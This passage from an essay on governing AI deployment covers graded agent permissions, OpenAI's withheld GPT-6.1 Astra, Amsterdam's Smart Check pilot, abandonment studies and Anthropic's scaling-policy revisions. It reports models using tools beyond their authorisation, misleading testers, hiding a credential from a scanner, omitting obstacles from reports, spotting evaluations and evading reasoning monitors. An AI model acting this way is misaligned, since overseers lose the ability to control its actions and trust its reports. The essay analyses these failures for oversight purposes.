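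Operators now get approval to expand largely one area and one set of conditions at a time. A deployment permit specifies the areas, types of road and conditions in which the cars may drive, and a company needs the DMV's approval to go beyond them. It must also satisfy the commission on passenger safety. In January 2024 Waymo asked to carry passengers in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco, and the commission's staff approved the request in March despite protests from local governments. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger territory across the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval to charge for rides there. Rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles in an ordinary-sized vehicle before a company moves up a stage. They would also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size,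 speeds or territory without suspending its permit.

AI laboratories could copy car regulators by naming the conditions under which a system may be used. A permit to drive in San Francisco does not cover driving in mountain snow, whereas the "general release" of a chatbot covers nearly any topic in nearly any country. But car regulators can detect failures more easily than officials at the benefits agency can, because a collision is easier to see than a wrongly stopped payment that nobody appeals.

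### Permission for each type of action

An agent need not have the same freedom in everything it does. The benefits agency could let it act alone where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo, and require a person's approval elsewhere:

| Action | Permission at first | Evidence for more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Read the assigned claim file | Acts alone | None needed |
| Send a standard reminder | Acts alone; staff read a sample | None needed |
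| Write a letter in its own words | A caseworker approves each one | Caseworkers rarely change anything important |
| Stop a payment | A caseworker approves each one | Enough clean cases to meet the limit of 40 households |
| Change its own permissions | Never | None would be enough |

Useful steps exist between requiring human approval and allowing full autonomy. For example, the agent might announce a suspension that takes effect in five working days unless a caseworker or the claimant objects. The agency would save time on clear cases, and an honest claimant would get a chance to send a missing payslip before the rent was due.

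Caseworkers' corrections are the natural evidence for deciding whether to give the agent more freedom, but they are easy to misread. If caseworkers overrule the agent once in 2,000 suspensions, the agent may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the cases. The agency can tell the difference by having a second team review some of the approved suspensions without seeing the first decision.

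Approving actions individually can fail when an agent takes many of them. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the agent's authority, independently of the others. The chance that the agent exceeds its authority at least once is about 1% over ten actions and 63% over a thousand. Lavi's Right-to-Act rule, which checks each decision against a list of conditions, would catch only breaches visible in a single step.

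Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* to regulate the length of an agent's sequence of actions instead. He is mainly concerned with agents that might cause human extinction. He assumes that developers can identify and remove any single action that is harmful in normal circumstances, and that a few actions together are not much riskier. In his view, the danger comes from thousands or millions of actions that an agent has planned together. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has very low risk, an agent may take *T* actions before a person has to intervene. Experience at that length may then justify *T* + 1.

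Counting an agent's actions has two practical advantages over existing rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but an agent can gain much of its planning ability from computation it does after training. A regulator can also count an agent's actions without knowing the state of the whole world around it.

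The weak point is the assumption that one more action adds only a little risk. OpenAI's long-running model hid a credential from a scanner by storing it in separate pieces, which looked harmless until the model put them together. A single action completed the evasion. It is also unclear what counts as an action, because one command can start a program that does ten thousand things. A limit on length is still useful for the benefits agency. For example, if the agent stopped for review after 50 claims, a faulty update could affect at most 50 households before somebody looked. The agency would also need a monitor that examines the whole sequence, like the one OpenAI added.

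Stricter control makes a system less useful. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent that asks permission for everything will rarely exceed its authority, but a caseworker might finish the job faster without the agent.

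### Withdrawing AI from particular decisions

An organisation can also deliberately limit a system's help in some situations, leaving those decisions to people, while its permission stays the same in others. In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) call this *algorithmic resignation*. They want organisations to build the limits into the software, because a written policy against using AI for certain decisions depends on busy employees obeying it.

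Bhatt and Sargeant give three grounds for withholding an AI system's help in some situations. The first is the system's performance, for example when a case is unlike its training data or its output is very uncertain. The second is the user's expertise, since a prediction may help junior doctors more than senior ones, although it could also correct an experienced doctor's overconfidence. The third is the legal and professional setting. For example, a law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but block it from advising clients. The software can hide its answer completely or show it with a warning.

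Suppose that after a year with caseworkers still checking, the benefits agency finds that the agent wrongly flagged 100 honest claimants, 60 of them among the 8,000 self-employed. If the agency withdraws the agent from self-employed claims, it can expect about 40 wrongful flags a year on the other 92,000. It would then just meet its limit even without the caseworkers' check, although a prudent director would want some margin for a bad year. If the agency had to make one decision for all claims, it would have to keep the check on every claim or accept 100 stopped payments.

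The agency could not have drawn this line from the original trials. A trial with no recorded errors doesn't show which cases the system will get wrong, and the system's confidence estimates help only if they tend to be lower when it is wrong. Withdrawing the system also sends the hardest cases to people, who may do worse than it did. The agency should measure caseworkers' errors on self-employed claims before assuming they will do better.

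Treating users differently causes its own problems. Bhatt and Sargeant warn that denying the system to some employees may amount to unequal treatment, and that a warning may then be better than a ban. But a warning does little to restrain an employee who has a quota to meet. Bhatt and Sargeant also note that managers and employees may want more AI than is good for the organisation. If caseworkers with a backlog can get the agent's help by reclassifying a self-employed claimant as an employee, some of them will, so the agency has to record every reclassification and give the auditors access to those records.

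## How organisations have refused or abandoned systems

Some organisations have rejected a system after building it, or stopped using one already in use. OpenAI refused to release a finished model in September 2026, and the city of Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after a trial in 2023. Most cases that become public involve systems already in full use, so these two organisations stopped earlier than usual.

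### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could browse the web and use apps by itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, in October. The model performed well. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) cites newspaper reports that it could complete challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. According to CBS News, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it did better than earlier models on "laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult.

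But the model had got worse in two other respects. It went beyond what users had authorised, for example by using outside tools and services without asking, and it misled testers about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI had reported an improvement in the first respect only weeks earlier, when it described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

The improvement and the first fault may be connected. Suppose the benefits agency asks an agent to check a claimant's wages, and the payroll database denies it access. Instead of giving up, a persistent agent looks for another source, which might be a payslip already on file or a caseworker's password. If training rewards the agent for finishing the task regardless of how, both kinds of persistence grow. The second fault makes the first much harder to correct, because if the agent uses the password but reports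 that it found a payslip, the agency has nothing to investigate.

Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the published reasons for this refusal concerned the model's conduct. A model can fall short on conduct without crossing any of those thresholds, so outsiders had no written rule to check the decision against.

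### What outsiders said about the refusal

Most of the experts who commented approved of the decision but did not want such decisions left to the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC, which described the refusal as a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety, reported that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute wanted regulators to monitor and verify safety. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, was more critical, calling it "kind of crazy" that companies were still developing these capabilities after the summer's incidents.

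Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little too simple, because all brakes fail occasionally and a regulator would want to know how often. Baronchelli accepted that OpenAI's published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that figure, outsiders could judge that the faults were of a serious kind, but not whether the company had been strict or lenient.

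OpenAI also lost fairly little by refusing. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released a successor on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. A company with no older model to sell would have had much more to lose. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while OpenAI was facing criticism over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, so good publicity was of some use to it. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned product and admitted that its newest model had misled the company's own testers, and a company is unlikely to invent such an admission for publicity.

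### What had changed by November

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but Engadget reports that the company intended to use the same *base model* (the network before developers train it for particular tasks and conduct) in later versions of GPT-6. It planned to look for the root cause of the faults and to reward correct behaviour in further training. OpenAI cancelled the product but planned to reuse its base model, which helps explain why Engadget called the decision a cancellation while Beaumont called it a delay.

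On 26 October OpenAI published safety documents for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The addendum has separate parts on respecting warnings and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Models that share a version number do not necessarily share the same faults, and a customer who remembered only that OpenAI had refused "6.1" could easily have confused the two.

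GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers how honest a model is when it meets an obstacle. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent that could not open 5 of 50 claim files might write that it had checked the claims and not mention the five. This would misinform the caseworker even if each sentence of the report could be defended.

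OpenAI seems to have largely fixed the model's failure to respect limits, but the model's reporting was still worse than that of the September model. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the model that OpenAI withheld. OpenAI may have been right to withhold one model and release the other, since omitting an obstacle may be a milder fault than giving a false account, and the company had since added safeguards. But it had never said how much misreporting it would accept, so its customers cannot tell whether the new model met the old standard or the company relaxed it.

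The similar test scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground if scores merely hold steady while models get better at spotting evaluations. After the release, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" was common and that most users' feedback was negative. One writer's collection of reactions cannot show how often the model oversteps, but it does describe the failure Barez had warned about in September. Barez said that training a model on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem, and he asked for evidence that the improvement held elsewhere.

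### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience is easier to study because the city let outsiders examine its system in detail. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the system with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in June 2025.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send some to colleagues who look for fraud and mistakes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which ones to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more of the incorrect applications, and treat applicants more equally than caseworkers did. Officials estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and spare 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive too much usually have to pay it back. They also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which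 the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

The city's team built Smart Check with unusual care. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for them. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up the contributions of each characteristic, so staff could see how much someone's assets had raised their score. A person investigated each flagged applicant, and a flag alone did not stop anyone's benefits.

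### Testing and correcting the bias

The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Removing nationality had not prevented this, because the remaining characteristics still differed between groups. In response, the team *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more and others less.

The standard form of the technique works as follows. Suppose that 1,000 past investigations include 400 of foreign nationals, and that investigators found problems in 240 of those 400 cases and in 260 of the other 600. Problems then appear in 50% of all cases, but in 60% of the foreign nationals' cases and 43% of the rest. To remove the link between nationality and outcome, the team gives each case a weight equal to the number expected if there were no link, divided by the actual number:

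| Past cases | Actual number | Number expected with no link | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign national, problem found | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Foreign national, no problem | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Dutch national, problem found | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Dutch national, no problem | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After weighting, problems make up half the total in both groups, and the model learns less from patterns that only separate the groups. The weighting corrects an error in the records if the original difference came from caseworkers investigating foreigners more harshly, but gives up some accuracy for equal treatment if the difference was real. The records alone cannot show which explanation is true.

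In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting largely removed the difference between Dutch and foreign applicants, and the city prepared to try the model on real applications.

### The Participation Council's objections

Before the trial, the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, their advocates and other outsiders. Members feared the model would discriminate, and they objected to a system that treated people who asked for help as possible frauds. They still opposed the model after its results on the bias tests improved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city also asked for advice, thought the model's problems could not be fixed.

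The officials reasonably replied that caseworkers were already deciding whom to investigate, and that nobody had held their judgement to the standards the city applied to the model. If the city refused Smart Check, applicants would remain exposed to any prejudices the caseworkers had. But the officials were assuming that the city should keep investigating applicants in much the same way, which was part of what the council disputed. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the trial.

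### The pilot and the decision to stop

For three months in 2023, Smart Check assessed almost 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved one. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than foreign nationals and men. The journalists' own analysis found that it was also more likely to misjudge applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

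One likely reason is that the old records covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered applicants more generally, so a correction that balanced the first group might not balance the second. Chance may also have contributed. If a model in a pilot wrongly flags 15% of 400 honest women and 10% of 400 honest men, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about half a percentage point to nearly ten. A city that checks many groups in a pilot of this size will probably find some gaps that are due to chance and miss some real ones.

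In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city had spent about €500,000 on it. Caseworkers went back to choosing cases themselves, so the decision protected applicants from the model's errors but not from the caseworkers'.

Stopping was the right decision on these results, because a model that flags more people for investigation without helping to find more problems has no benefit to justify its harm. Amsterdam could see this because it had stated the model's purpose in advance. If it had aimed only to "modernise" its checks, a three-month trial without a scandal might have looked like a success.

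### Performance, permissibility or both

The reason for a refusal is clearer if one asks whether the organisation would still have refused a system that did its task perfectly. OpenAI probably would still have refused GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could complete difficult tasks, and the main complaint was that it did things nobody had allowed it to do, so the refusal rested chiefly on permissibility. Its false reports raise questions about both permissibility and whether the system works, because a user who cannot trust an agent's account of its work cannot be sure the work is done.

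Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check because it failed at its task and because its errors affected some groups more than others. The second reason is partly about whether using the system was permissible, but more accurate predictions could have removed it. The city probably would not have refused a perfect model, since it started the pilot over the Participation Council's objections. The council had refused on a ground that no pilot could test, and the city did not accept that argument when it stopped the system, although the council got the result it wanted.

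If someone offers Amsterdam a more accurate model, the city's own reasons for stopping will no longer apply, and the council will have to argue its case again.

### Abandonment in the public record

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined how often organisations abandon AI systems, and why. They used the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Searching the field that describes the owner's response for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" gave 143 cases. They removed 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the owner had only updated the system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandonments, 77 of them after deployment.

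They also surveyed 28 people who help build or manage AI systems. These practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. The two groups of cases look very different:

| Reason contributing to abandonment | Incidents, according to the text (of 91) | Incidents, according to the table (of 91) | Systems abandoned in the survey (of 12) |
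|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected | 48 | 45 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Changes or conflicts within the organisation | 3 | 10 | 8 |

A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. The second and third columns should match, but Chappidi and Singh's text and table give different counts for four of the six categories. Most of the differences are small. The largest, 3 versus 10 for organisational reasons, changes which of the last two categories is rarer, but ethical concerns dominate the incidents on either count.

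The contrast between incidents and survey answers comes largely from how cases get into each collection. Teams rarely tell anyone that they dropped a model because its data were poor, but journalists do report on chatbots that insult users. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 systems, 900 before deployment and 100 after. If journalists hear of 1 in 100 of the early cases and 60 in 100 of the late ones, the public record will contain 9 early cases and 60 late ones. Then 87% of the recorded abandonments will have happened after deployment, compared with 10% of all abandonments. The 85% that Chappidi and Singh found is therefore compatible with organisations dropping most systems early.

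Public accounts of why a system was dropped may not give the real reason. Critics publicise a system's harms, but its owner may have dropped it to save money. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics accused of spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it going, according to Chappidi and Singh. Some companies must also claim to have stopped on principle when they ran out of funds, since principle earns them more credit.

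The repository counts incidents rather than systems, and some incidents, such as a fraudster's use of a cloned voice, may involve no system that an owner could sensibly abandon. The figure of 91 out of 2,109 therefore does not mean that owners give up only 4% of harmful systems.

The survey is far too small to measure how common any reason is. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks, mailing lists and workshops, and the volunteers found it easier to describe projects that had continued, reporting 23 that they considered justified. The survey does show some reasons for abandonment that do not appear in incident records. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems had reached deployment. A team trying to identify fishing operations likely to involve labour abuse stopped while defining the problem, because it lacked reliable examples to train a model. Another team had reached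 the evaluation stage when it realised that a colleague's method was not scientifically rigorous, which it might have discovered with less work at the start.

Of 28 practitioners, five had wanted to stop a project that went ahead, and none of the five cited an ethical reason. One had warned that a model for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. Most of the 28 said their organisation had no set procedure for deciding whether to build or stop. In such an organisation, an engineer with doubts has to start an argument, because there is no scheduled decision at which she can raise them.

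### Six stages of a campaign to end an algorithm

When an owner doesn't stop of its own accord, outsiders may try to make it. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted to end because of the harm they did or might do. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers built a timeline for each case and sorted the events into six stages:

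| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists, or that it does harm | Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing model for more than a year before a public report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a home care algorithm would affect 1,200 patients |
| Dissemination | Critics publicise what they found | Tenants protested outside their building against a planned face recognition system |
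| Dialogue | The owner answers, or tries not to | An American eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about its chatbot's harmful advice, then retracted |
| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or the law ends it | Oregon halted a four-year trial of a child welfare model two weeks after a news story about it |
| Death | The owner removes the system and deals with its effects | Exam boards in Britain replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments |

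A campaign can skip or repeat stages. Some owners tried to repair a system before abandoning it. Owners chose to abandon most of the 24 systems themselves, though often after public pressure. Courts and regulators took much longer, sometimes several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. An organisation that refuses a bad system before deployment spares the people affected this kind of legal fight.

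Johnson and colleagues chose their cases for variety and good documentation, so the figure of 24 out of 40 does not estimate a campaign's chance of success. They also counted a system as abandoned if one user gave it up, even if others kept it. Their finding that owners were more likely to act when the dispute was public is plausible, but the highly visible cases may also have been the most harmful.

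The six stages describe Smart Check only partly and GPT-6.1 Astra hardly at all. Amsterdam told the Participation Council about Smart Check before using it, so nobody had to discover it, and OpenAI's own testers diagnosed the problems with Astra. In the other cases, outsiders had to obtain documents, recruit patients or go to court to get the kind of information that Amsterdam and OpenAI already had in their files.

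After a system is switched off, someone still has to find its past errors, and owners usually give this last stage too little attention. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had already been making decisions, the owner did not reconsider them. Employers did not reread the applications that a hiring tool had rejected. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

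### How abandoned systems return

An organisation may abandon a system and later end up using a very similar one. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the owner had brought the system back, so their 91 cases include only systems that were still abandoned as of late 2025.

A suspended or abandoned system can return in another place, after a pause, or under a new name. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later ran them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. PredPol, whose predictive policing software dozens of American police departments had used, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, after Los Angeles and other cities had dropped the product. Two years later SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers.

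Some organisations abandon only part of a system. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its analysis of applicants' faces and kept the rest. This addressed the objection that a face reveals little about how well someone will work, but not the concerns of people who oppose automated screening altogether.

The return of an abandoned system is hardest to notice when it comes from a different supplier. Three practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisations had found it cheaper or easier to get a system from outside than to finish their own. If a team abandons its own model because it could not find reliable data, a vendor's model may have the same weakness, and buyers in another department may never have heard why the first project ended.

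It is often legitimate for an organisation to return to a system it refused or abandoned. OpenAI did nothing improper by planning to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the faults might lie in later training that it could redo. People who abandoned systems for lack of time or staff would have good reason to try again with more of both. But someone should check that the change has dealt with the reason for the refusal.

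### What a refusal should record

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down, and keep up to date, the conditions under which they would reconsider an abandoned system. Suppose the benefits agency refuses to let the vendor's agent stop payments without a caseworker's check. Its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agency refused | Any software that stops or delays a payment before a caseworker has checked the case, whatever its name or supplier |
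| Reason about performance | After 3,000 clean trials, the error rate could still be 0.1%, and the limit is 0.04% |
| Reason about permissibility | Appeals take three months, and claimants cannot wait that long for rent money |
| What would reopen the question | About 7,500 clean trials of the exact version proposed, and appeals decided within ten working days |
| What is left over | The vendor holds copies of 3,000 claim files and must delete them |
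| Who can reopen it | The director, with the head of appeals keeping her veto |
| Who receives a copy | The fraud team, the purchasing and computing departments, and the claimants' panel |
| Next review | In twelve months |

The first entry needs the most care. Naming only version 4 of the vendor's agent could allow version 5 to be adopted without a review, while naming "AI for fraud detection" would also rule out the ranking model. Describing what the software would do to claimants avoids both problems.

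The agency should keep the two kinds of reason separate because each requires different evidence. More trials can address the error rate, but even perfect trials would not speed up appeals. If Amsterdam had recorded the Participation Council's objection as unresolved, anyone proposing a more accurate Smart Check would also have to answer that objection.

The new trials should use claims the vendor has never seen, so that the vendor cannot have trained its agent on them. The agency therefore has to withhold some test cases from the vendor, even after a refusal, when it has most reason to ask for them.

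A record like this can also make an organisation too cautious. Officials may treat an old refusal as settled long after the appeals office has cleared its backlog, because leaving it alone takes no effort and reopening it might bring blame. Setting a review date means someone has to check whether the reasons still hold. If they don't, the agency should consider the system again as it would any new request.

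## Holding back when competitors do not

When an organisation decides not to deploy or expand an AI system, a competitor may supply something similar. Developers often treat this as a reason to go ahead, arguing that if they hold back, someone less careful will not, and the public will suffer the same harm with weaker safeguards.

Only organizations with competitors can use this argument. If the benefits agency refuses to stop payments automatically, no rival agency will stop them instead. But the agent's vendor could say that another company would sell the agency something worse, and AI laboratories make a similar argument about each other.

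### What the argument assumes

The argument against holding back combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: a rival will deploy a comparable system soon, that system will do at least as much harm, and a careful developer gains useful influence by staying at the frontier.

Past releases show how quickly rivals catch up. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the company was saying China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. An eight-month lead gives defenders time to repair a great many flaws, even if it is short enough to make a permanent refusal to release look futile. A release can also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on the released model's answers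 (*distillation*). A developer that cites a rival's progress should therefore estimate how much of that progress would have happened without its own release.

Whether the rival's system would be as harmful depends partly on its safeguards, which outsiders usually can't test before release, and partly on the type of harm. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little danger. With accidents, each model adds its own risk. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, that didn't make other companies' models less likely to do something similar. A developer therefore can't excuse the risk of its own model escaping by pointing out that a rival's might escape too.

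Influence is the hardest of the three to test, because a company can always say its influence will come later. Good evidence would be a rival adopting an expensive practice it had no other reason to adopt. A rival publishing a similar policy is weaker evidence, since the SaferAI study found that companies can publish a framework and leave out most of what matters.

### Less harmful or permissible

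The philosopher Bernard Williams described the moral problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and says that if he refuses, it will go to someone who will do the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as equally responsible for what he does and for what someone else does after he refuses.

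Even if only results matter, the argument shows just that deploying is better than one particular alternative. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends Anthropic's position by supposing that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if another company in the race does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But continuing still leaves a 20% chance that things go badly, which is far above the risk tolerance any regulator has set for a dangerous industry. The benefits agency would not accept an agent that wrongly stopped 400 payments a year just because another vendor's agent would wrongly stop 800.

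The comparison also assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it continues. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the probability of a good outcome is 70%. If the extra competition also makes every company rush, lowering both figures by ten percentage points, the probability falls to 60%, which is no better than stopping. An agreement that slowed everyone down might be better than either.

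If all the argument's claims are true, deployment is the less harmful of two bad options. That may excuse a company that has seriously tried to get a better option, such as a rule that also binds its rivals, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable to the people exposed to it. The argument also can't justify violating an absolute prohibition. For example, nobody may sell an app that undresses people in photographs just because others sell them.

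### When every company adds only a little

Absolute risk is all the risk a system or an industry still poses with safeguards in place, while marginal risk is only the part that one release adds. Suppose ten companies each have a new model, and society will tolerate at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year.

| Type of danger | All ten release | One holds back | All ten hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
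| Accidents: each model independently has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe | 2.96% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Misuse: criminals have a 3% chance of causing one if they can get any of the models | 3% | 3% | 0% |

Each company can truthfully report that it adds about 0.3 percentage points in the first case and nothing in the second, even though the total is about three times what society will tolerate. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar pattern in 1975. A hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each steal one bean from every villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take all the food.

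Marginal risk is the right figure for predicting what one company's refusal would achieve. Withholding a translation tool much like fifty free ones, for example, protects nobody and inconveniences its users. But marginal risk doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable. Giving every company the same 1% limit doesn't solve this, because ten companies that each add 0.3% would all pass while the total reached about 3%. Someone would have to divide the 1% among them, leaving each with about 0.1%, and no company can impose that on its rivals.

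### How OpenAI and Anthropic use the comparison

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

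The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders dispute the decision. The other conditions are weaker. In the misuse example, all ten companies could show that they don't increase the overall risk. Being more protective than a careless rival is also easy. If the rival's filter stops 20% of dangerous requests, a filter that stops 30% is more protective.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with a third version that made competitors' behaviour central. The table compares Version 2.2 with the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

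| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels | Anthropic will pursue its own safety plans whatever others do, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If tests are inconclusive | It acts as though the model has crossed the threshold | It explains its assessment in a Risk Report |
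| If safeguards fall short | It uses equally strong temporary measures or withdraws the model, and pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate | For highly capable models, it delays if it clearly leads or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures; otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind. This is the most likely case and perhaps the most dangerous, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay when it arises.

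Version 3.4 handles marginal risk more openly than OpenAI's clause. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors already created. If its decision relies partly on that comparison, Anthropic must also describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how they affected the decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can then see when the company considers the absolute risk significant and is going ahead anyway.

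### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory study is finished. The American government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

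The policy adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He points out that Anthropic now has no fixed condition to meet before a release. It promises a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He also worries that the company will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause.

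Anthropic's defenders can reply that it never made an unconditional promise. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and had warned in earlier text that it might loosen its safeguards if rivals went ahead without similar ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argued before the rewrite that such commitments were first attempts, which companies should test and revise as they do their products. Williams and Freund also think that, on balance, admitting constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that the company won't follow, but they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

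The charge is still largely fair. An engineer who chose Anthropic because it had promised to pause could expect changes to the tests and thresholds, but she had less reason to expect Anthropic to drop the promise itself as the more demanding thresholds approached.

### How to recognise a limit moved under pressure

A justified revision to a limit rests on something the organisation has learned, and would make sense even if no product were waiting for approval. A revision is more suspicious if it comes just before the old limit would have stopped a system, or if no plausible result could lead to a refusal under the new one. An organisation can make its motives clearer by applying the old limit to any system already under review and the new one only to later systems.

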